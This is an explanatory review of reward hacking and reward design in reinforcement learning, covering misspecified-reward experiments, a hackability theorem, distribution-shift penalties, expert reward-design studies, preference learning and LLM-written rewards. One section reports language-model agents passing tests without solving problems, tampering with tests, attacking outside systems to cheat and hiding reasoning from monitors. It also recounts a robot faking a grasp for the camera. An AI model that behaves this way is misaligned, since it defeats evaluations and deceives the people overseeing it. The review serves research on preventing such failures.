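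Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable through longer training, finer control and better information. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward, although larger networks had done no harm with the same proxy. In traffic, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With smaller steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. More testing for infections gave the epidemic agent better information, but its true reward fell slightly.

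They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. No method worked on every task. The one that did best on the epidemic task rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88% of the time, but only 57% of the time on one of the traffic tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

How much these results prove depends on whether the "true" reward deserves the name. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the cost to a patient with little money. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit justifies about 4,200 extra units. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same task the other way round, with health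 as the true reward and a proxy that puts saving money first. The epidemic result is open to a similar doubt, since the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both infections and restrictions low. The traffic results are stronger evidence, because hardly anyone would want a car stuck on a slip road. (Some Riverraid agents also exploited a bug that held the plane still while the game continued, which earned a high reward for surviving without shooting.)

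### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies could never cause such a reversal. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of rewards is hackable if the two rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. In an unhackable pair, one reward may still rate two policies as equal when the other rates one of them higher.

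Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms together at 2.

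The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, so its expected return is 0.5 under both rewards. Another policy always cleans only the kitchen, so it earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. The first policy scores higher under the proxy, even though the owner prefers the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy reward is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning that it ranks some policy above a truly better one. There are two exceptions. Either the proxy or the true reward may give every policy the same return, or both may rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception, but the theorem allows both. Doubling a reward or adding a potential-based term keeps the order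 the same.

The proof depends on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = sum over states and actions of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. If these visit counts are used as coordinates, each policy is a point in space and a reward function is a direction. A policy's return depends on how far along that direction its point lies, so policies with equal returns lie on a flat surface perpendicular to it.

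If a policy gives every action some chance in every state, small changes to those chances can move its point a little way in any direction that policies can reach, so the point sits at the centre of a small ball made up entirely of policies. For each reward, a flat surface through the centre contains the policies with the same return as the central one. If the two surfaces differ, they cut the ball into four wedges, and the pair is hackable because every policy in one of the wedges is better than the central policy under the first reward and worse under the second. To be unhackable, the two rewards must share a surface and increase on the same side of it, so that they agree throughout the ball. They then rank all policies the same way, because the difference between any two policies can be scaled down to fit inside the ball without changing which one has the higher return.

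Ignoring poor policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the set of policies that come close to the best possible proxy return still contains such a ball. So does the set of policies that are almost deterministic. But a finite set of policies contains no such ball, and if at least two of its policies have different visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually turning the reward's direction towards its opposite, avoiding any direction that makes all the policies equal. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so the reward at the first new tie ranks equally some policies that the original reward ranked differently, but it reverses no rankings. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set, which is why the cleaning robot had a safe proxy until it could act at random. This is little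 help with a typical robot, whose neural network can vary its behaviour continuously.

The theorem is also less alarming than it sounds, because it treats a tiny disagreement between two policies the same as a disaster and does not account for whether training would ever lead from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change instead of washing dishes and earn no reward, but an agent is unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes.

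### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on how people choose proxies. A designer pictures typical behaviour and picks a quantity that correlates with success there. Among human drivers, for instance, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes. The definition therefore uses a base policy to represent typical behaviour. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

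Under this definition, stopping cars on the slip road is reward hacking, because commutes become longer than they were with human drivers. A policy that improves on human driving but falls short of the best possible does not count. The definition also excludes a reward that is the opposite of the true one, since nobody would have chosen it as a proxy. However, what counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. A HalfCheetah that slides forward on its back does better than one that moves at random, so the sliding would not be reward hacking if the base policy were random.

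The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure the gains in both rewards over the base policy in standard deviations, taken across the base policy's states and actions. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. The reasoning is short. Under the base policy, the proxy is r times the true reward plus an unrelated part with weight √(1 − r²). A new policy can raise the average of that unrelated part only by changing which situations it visits, and the most it can gain this way is √χ² standard deviations. Whatever proxy gain remains must come from the true reward.

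With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. χ² rises quickly when the new policy spends more time in situations that used to be rare. If human drivers spend 0.1% of the time stopped on a slip road and the new policy spends 10% there, χ² is about 9.8, even if nothing else changes.

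The remedy is to subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate √χ² with a second network, trained to distinguish the new policy's situations from the base policy's. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions and uses the KL divergence, which rises more slowly for rare situations. In the slip-road example, the KL divergence would be about 0.37. Comparing actions can also miss the problem. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy every five minutes differs little from it in each action, but can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

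They tested the penalties on the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks, on a language model with a reward learned from human preferences, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
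|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its base policy. The χ² penalty prevented this in all five cases. In traffic and insulin it also achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the epidemic only about 11%. (For the language model, comparing actions and comparing visits amount to the same thing.)

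These figures are for the best penalty weight in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward, something a designer often can't do. The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to. Human driving provides one for traffic, but a robot that hasn't learned to walk has nothing comparable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition but corrects the proxy itself with feedback.

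### Reward hacking in language models

Language models now provide much of the new evidence, because developers train them on proxies such as user ratings and automated tests of code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews findings up to September 2026. Models working as agents write code that passes a test without solving the problem, look up the answers or interfere with the test itself, sometimes despite instructions not to. When developers block one route, the models often try another, and in July 2026 some attacked outside computer systems, apparently to cheat on a test. Methods of cheating have become more sophisticated as models have improved, but findings are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Tests that are harder to exploit reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps detect cheating, but if developers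 also train the model on the monitor's verdict, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

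## What mistakes do experts make when they write rewards?

People reported the failures above because they stood out, so they don't show how often designers get a reward wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, looked for more ordinary mistakes. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then studied the results of this process in a task small enough to work out the best policy for any reward.

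### A grid with food and water

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid of 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 squares, with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some of the squares. At each of 200 steps, the agent moves to a neighbouring square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A good agent therefore eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and goes back to the food.

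A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The task metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1], which is a sparse reward. A designer who wants faster learning might also reward the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, since it has to drink before it can eat.

Booth and colleagues built 5,196 reward functions by choosing each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and leaving out combinations that obviously reward drinking forever. They trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state. They ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did on the task metric over all of training. They repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate, which controls how far each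 new experience shifts the estimates.

The rankings of these rewards were barely correlated across discount factors or learning rates, whereas they would have been similar if some rewards were simply better than others. Kendall's rank correlation measures how often two rankings put a pair of reward functions in the same order. It is 1 if they always do, 0 if they do half the time and −1 if they never do. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 the correlation was 0.07, which means the rankings agreed on about 54% of pairs. It was 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5, and 0.11 between the two learning rates.

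Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. This test used 107 reward functions that people had written and compared four algorithms, Q-learning and three that use neural networks (PPO, DDQN and A2C). Five of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth pair, PPO and A2C, which work in similar ways, had a correlation of 0.25, and the best reward for both was the unshaped [0, 0, 1, 1].

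Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. A reward function is overfitted to one learning setup if it beats some alternative there but loses to it across a wider range of setups. In their most extreme case, agents trained with the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] spent 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with DDQN, but only 107 with A2C. That is about 46 steps per episode with DDQN and one step every 47 episodes with A2C. They had picked this reward because the gap was so large, and the gap shrank when they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The ranges they give for the new averages are centred on about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

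The correlations probably exaggerate the problem a little. Many of the 5,196 rewards must perform almost equally well, and ten agents per reward are too few to rank similar rewards reliably. A low discount factor also changes the task, because at 0.5 a meal nine steps away counts for only 0.2% of its value. But chance can't explain the largest differences. When Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more agents per setting on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], the average score was about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99.

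A researcher who tunes a reward while developing an algorithm, then compares other algorithms on the same reward, gives their own an advantage. Tests that remove one component to see whether it helps can be biased in the same way, since the reward may suit the algorithm with that component.

### Thirty people write a reward

For the second part of the study, 30 people from four US research universities wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All had done research on or with reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. In an hour, each participant chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. They thought aloud as they worked. The food and water moved to new corners for each agent, and the reward had to work wherever the food and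 water were.

All but one of the participants (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions. To check the submissions, Booth and colleagues found the best policy under each participant's reward and discount factor and compared its task metric with that of the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. In the hardest layouts, with food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16, or 53%, were misspecified for at least some layouts.

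Participant P25's reward, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], shows how this happens. An agent that stands at the water and drinks at every step is hungry but never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. The table shows a lucky trip to food nine steps away, the farthest it can be on the smaller grid. The agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, then eats for ten steps, the average time it takes to become thirsty.

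| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry only | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat, with thirst striking on the last step | 10 | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1 = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 2.65, or 0.09 per step |

The task metric gives the trip 10 and drinking 0, but P25's reward favors drinking, which earns 0.3 per step, while the trip earns 0.09 per step even if the agent doesn't become thirsty on the way. The chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%. An agent that becomes thirsty on the way has to turn back, losing 1 per step, and including those trips lowers the average to about −0.08 per step. If the food is only three steps away, the average rises to about 0.32, slightly more than drinking earns, so whether such a reward works can depend on the layout. Replacing the 0.3 with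 zero wouldn't fix the reward for the longer distance, because a trip without thirst would then earn −0.35 in total and drinking would earn 0.

P25 reasoned that the best state, having neither need, deserved 1, that the worst, having both, deserved −1, and that quenching thirst was better than satisfying hunger. This is a sensible rating of the four states, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so it also matters how long it can stay in a state and what it must go through to reach a better one. Under P25's rewards, the agent can stay in the second-best state forever, while to keep eating it must spend nine steps in the worst state between one meal and the next.

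Of the 30 participants, 83% rated states in this way at some point, while 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water when it should be looking for food, yet P23's own reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], has this fault when food and water are in opposite corners.

The participants also overfitted their rewards. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if an earlier attempt beat it by 20,000 points with at least one of the three algorithms, which was true for 15 of the 22. P20, for example, had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which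 scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The threshold is fairly low, equal to four more steps without hunger per episode. The test also didn't use each participant's own algorithm and settings, so some of the 15 may just have chosen a worse reward, rather than one that suited their own setup.

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task, and that it had an agreed metric, which many real tasks lack. The form of the reward may also have encouraged the main error, because a designer who has to give each state a number will naturally tend to rate the states. It also ruled out potential-based shaping, which is safe but depends on two successive states. And participants had some reason to shape the reward for faster learning, since they could win $10 for an agent that performed well over the whole of training. It is more worrying that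 so many experts changed the best policy without noticing, even though the grid had at most 36 squares.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Driving has no agreed task metric, so a designer can't test a reward as Booth and colleagues did. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks instead, most of which don't require training an agent. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors.

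| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive rather than for outcomes, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 shaped the reward; none of the 8 examined in detail gave a guarantee |
| Preference order | Two drives that the reward ranks differently from people | 7 of 9 ranked crashing above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal returns | All 9 tolerated far too many crashes |
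| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages | None catastrophic; one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term, such as passenger comfort | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
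| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, step length or how episodes end | 9 of 10 |

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would choose the parked car. The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has this reward:

reward = metres of progress + 0.05 × gain in speed (km/h) − 0.00002 × damage − 2 × overlap with the pavement − 2 × overlap with the other lane

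Damage and overlap run from 0 to 1. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and is wrecked in the other lane after 500 m earns 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501, while the parked car earns 0. Completing the route earns 1,003, so an agent wouldn't necessarily try to crash, but one that can't drive safely has no reason to stay parked.

Two of the nine rewards put crashing and parking in the right order, and the third check shows how much risk they tolerate. One is for crossing a junction. It takes away 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a crash, and gives 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing in 4 seconds earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Crashing halfway earns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit earns −1. If p is the chance of a successful crossing, going and waiting have the same expected return when

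0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours crossing over waiting even if the car crashes about once in every six attempts, or once every 110 m. Knox and colleagues compared all nine rewards with American crash statistics, and none required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest one tolerated about 2,000 times as many crashes as they estimated for such a driver.

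These comparisons are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume the length of some routes, one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, and a junction is more dangerous per metre than an open road. A designer might keep the crash penalty low on purpose, so that an untrained agent doesn't learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest first writing a true reward with an acceptable level of risk, then using a curriculum that raises the crash penalty to its full value as the driving improves.

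Knox and colleagues also tried to write some reward terms of their own for driving, and found even progress hard to define. If it is measured as the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Weighing terms against each other is also difficult, and they suggest using money as a common unit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone would count as a cost of $11.60, which a designer could add to the cost of fuel without choosing a weight.

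### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these checks rely on someone thinking of the right situation to test. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that the designer will miss some situations. Their robot treats the designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

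In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so she doesn't consider lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows its reward literally, it may drive straight through, because the reward doesn't penalize lava.

Inverse Reward Design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

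P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in training)

The expected true return is what a robot trained on the written reward would earn under the true reward. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

Suppose the robot considers three possible true rewards that differ only in the value of a lava square, which is −10, 0 or +10. The training map has no lava, so any behaviour there earns the same return under all three. The written reward is then equally probable under each of them, so the robot learns nothing about lava from it and stays uncertain. The map does have grass, and the written reward steers the robot away from it. If the designer had wanted the robot to walk on grass, that reward would have led to poor behaviour on the training map, and she probably wouldn't have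 written it. The robot therefore becomes confident about the value of grass.

The robot then plans cautiously, assuming each square gives the lowest of its plausible rewards. If the short route crosses one lava square and a detour carries a penalty of 0.4, the worst case is −10 for the short route and −0.4 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

An exact calculation would require working out the behaviour produced by every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used approximations, one of which treats the written reward as if it were a set of demonstrations of good behaviour on the training map. They tested the method on small grids where 5% of the squares were lava, which had been absent in training. The robot ran into lava less often than one that optimised the written reward literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training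 gave different readings for lava, one identifying it as grass and the other as the target, the robot went to the real target, where the sensors agreed.

In the hardest version, the robot received 50 numbers per square that indicated the terrain only indirectly, and the designer's reward relied on a classifier for grass, dirt and the target. The classifier misclassified some lava squares as the target, and both robots did worse, though Inverse Reward Design still helped.

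This caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it could ask the designer instead. The method also has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is practical on a grid but much harder for a humanoid.

Booth and colleagues' study partly supports the central assumption of Inverse Reward Design. Eleven of their participants wrote rewards that worked when food and water were close together but failed in the hardest layouts. Such a reward could reasonably be trusted only in layouts like those where it worked. But five rewards failed even in the easiest layouts. Rating states one by one is also a systematic error, whereas Inverse Reward Design assumes that designers make random errors and rarely make serious ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors for later work.

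### Scoring a reward against a person's rankings

Kendall's correlation can also compare the way a reward ranks behaviours with the way a person ranks them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use it to give a reward function a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run of behaviour. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by their returns, and the score is

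(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of trajectory pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function rates as equal, and Y is the number that only the person rates as equal. The score runs from −1 to 1. Adding a potential-based term to the reward function doesn't change the score if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states and continue indefinitely.

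In their example, also about driving, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the person agrees with the reward on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The score counts every pair equally, so it doesn't reflect how serious a mistake it is to rank a policy that crashes on 10% of trips above staying parked.

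Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners on the Hungry Thirsty task. The participants studied a ranking of 12 trajectories, then repeatedly chose between two ready-made reward functions. From the reward functions alone, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did so 93% of the time with the score, and 95% with both the score and a plot of the two rankings. They also found the choice less demanding with the score, rating their workload at about 1.9 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.2.

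The task favored the score because the ranking came from the task metric itself. A person would normally have to produce the ranking, and the study didn't count the time that takes.

In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 other practitioners set the weights themselves. They worked on Lunar Lander, where a simulated craft has to touch down between two flags and the reward has eight weights of very different sizes. They watched 15 pairs of video clips, and one of the researchers had marked the better landing in each pair. Each time they changed the weights, they saw the return for each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

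The difference is only just statistically significant, and the groups were tiny. The reported standard error for the group without the score is also 20 percentage points. With five people, this means that one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four rewards almost never. The score didn't save much effort either. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

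Muslimani and colleagues therefore wrote a smooth version of the score that a program can maximise directly, and used it to learn the eight weights from 148 pairs of clips. The learned rewards led to a landing on the pad 70% of the time, compared with every time for Lunar Lander's standard reward. Rewards from the participants who saw the score led to a landing on the pad about as often as the learned ones.

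## Can people's judgements or language models replace the hand-written reward?

The program that learned Lunar Lander's weights from pairs of clips still relied on a person to write the eight terms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already replaced the whole reward function, terms included, with a neural network called the reward model, which takes the observation and action at each step and outputs a reward. People only compared short clips of the agent's behaviour, without writing a formula or giving scores.

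### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised, using the reward model's output as its reward. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, called a tie or declined to judge. The program kept adjusting the reward model to fit the answers so far.

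To fit the model, the program adds up the predicted rewards over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings determines the chance that one beats the other. If the predicted rewards total 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the probability P that the person prefers the first is 0.88. The error for each answer is −ln of the probability the model gave that answer, so it is 0.13 if the person chose the first clip and 2.13 if they chose the second. Reducing the total error raises the predicted reward for whatever happens in the preferred clips.

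People make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This keeps the predicted probability of any answer from falling below 0.05, so one wrong answer adds at most about 3 to the error. Without this assumption, a wrong answer about two clips whose totals differ by 10 would add 10. They also trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged their outputs. They asked people about the pairs for which the three models' predictions differed most, although random pairs worked better on some tasks.

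The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, or under four seconds per comparison, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also wrote a reward by hand, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives in full:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Writing the reward by hand took two hours. The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. This is weak evidence, because it concerns a single behaviour and the researchers who made the comparisons also judged the flips.

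In a broader test on eight standard simulated tasks, Christiano and colleagues hid the hand-written reward from the agent and used it only to measure performance. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents did nearly as well as those trained on the reward itself, though training was less stable. Contractors made most of the comparisons, following written instructions. For Hopper, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right, with height as a tie-breaker. For the four-legged Ant, standing upright came first and speed second. The preference for standing upright apparently guided learning better than the upright bonus in the hand-written reward. So a designer still chose the terms and their order of importance, but didn't have to choose weights.

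People can only judge what a clip shows. Clips don't show torques, so Christiano and colleagues removed the effort penalties from these tasks. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object only appeared to do so, by putting its gripper between the object and the camera. The researchers added thick lines to the image to make depth easier to judge. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, about the same work, also says the method was susceptible to reward hacking.

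The comparisons have to continue during training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. A reward model can also need information about earlier steps. To reward a double backflip, it has to track how many times the robot has turned since it jumped. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught Hopper a double backflip from 300 comparisons with a model that takes earlier steps into account, while a model limited to the current step failed.

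### A language model writes the code

A reward model is a network that nobody can easily read or edit. Another approach keeps the reward as ordinary code but has a language model write it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, did this with GPT-4 in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the available variables, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
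2. The program trains a policy on each of them with PPO.
3. It scores each policy on the task metric and keeps the reward function with the highest score.
4. It shows GPT-4 that reward function, with a record of how each term and the task metric changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the program returns to step 2.

Each search runs for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so one finished reward function could take 400 training runs. In effect, the search automates the trial and error that most designers do by hand.

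The record in step 4 matters because the task metric alone doesn't show why a reward failed. According to its instructions, GPT-4 should use the record to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training, and to shrink any term that is far larger than the others. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task metric, scores fell by 28.6% on average across nine of the tasks.

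Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and compared its rewards with those written by the experts who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised gain of 52%. With a curriculum, it also produced the first simulated five-fingered hand that could spin a pen rapidly.

Both headline figures need some explanation. The 83% is 24 of the 29 tasks, and elsewhere Ma and colleagues describe Eureka as matching or beating the experts on 24 tasks, so the figure seems to include ties. The normalised score for a task is

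(Eureka − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

where each word stands for the task metric of a policy trained on that reward, and the sparse reward is the task metric itself. Suppose the policies succeed 40% of the time with Eureka's reward, 20% with the expert's and 10% with the sparse one. The score is then 30 / 10 = 3, a gain of 200%, although the robot still fails most of the time. To limit the effect of such cases, Ma and colleagues kept each task's score between 0 and 3 before averaging. A poor result can therefore lower a task's score by at most 1 from the expert's level, while a good one can raise it by up to 2.

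The comparison favored the experts in one way, because the settings for PPO had been tuned for their rewards. It also favored Eureka, which had selected its rewards with the same metric used in the comparison. Nobody recorded how many versions the experts had tried.

Eureka needs a task metric, and people wrote all 29 that it used. For a running humanoid, the metric was forward progress. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a metric may not match what people want, and that many tasks have none. They therefore tried replacing the automatic record with comments typed by a person who watched the humanoid run. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower but more steadily, and a large majority of 20 people who hadn't worked on the project preferred it to the one Eureka had optimised for speed.

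Researchers still use Eureka as a baseline, now with stronger models. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs Eureka's loop with GPT-6 Astra, but for only two rounds of two candidates each. In that version, an AI agent also builds the evaluator and decides which candidate did better.

### Replacing the task metric with a judge

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) remove the task metric from the search in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. Their Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses GPT-5, a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, to judge videos of the trained robot. GPT-5 first splits a written instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with a term for each. After training, it watches several attempts by each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. The program keeps the reward function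 with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a box, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. An early policy pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. A task metric would have given this policy full marks because the box reached the target, but GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at only 0.5. GPT-5 then revised the reward code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the contact strength of whichever hand was pressing less. This product is zero when either hand is off the box, so the robot earned nothing for pushing with its torso alone.

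Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with hand-written dense rewards. Eureka used the same language model and amount of training as RDA. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. They measured alignment with the instruction by having another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, rate videos. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
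|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Eureka's humanoid threw the package to the target, which counts as success but breaks the instruction. Most of the improvement came from analysing the videos. On the package task and a task where an arm plugs in a charger, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka that reused its best policy raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83.

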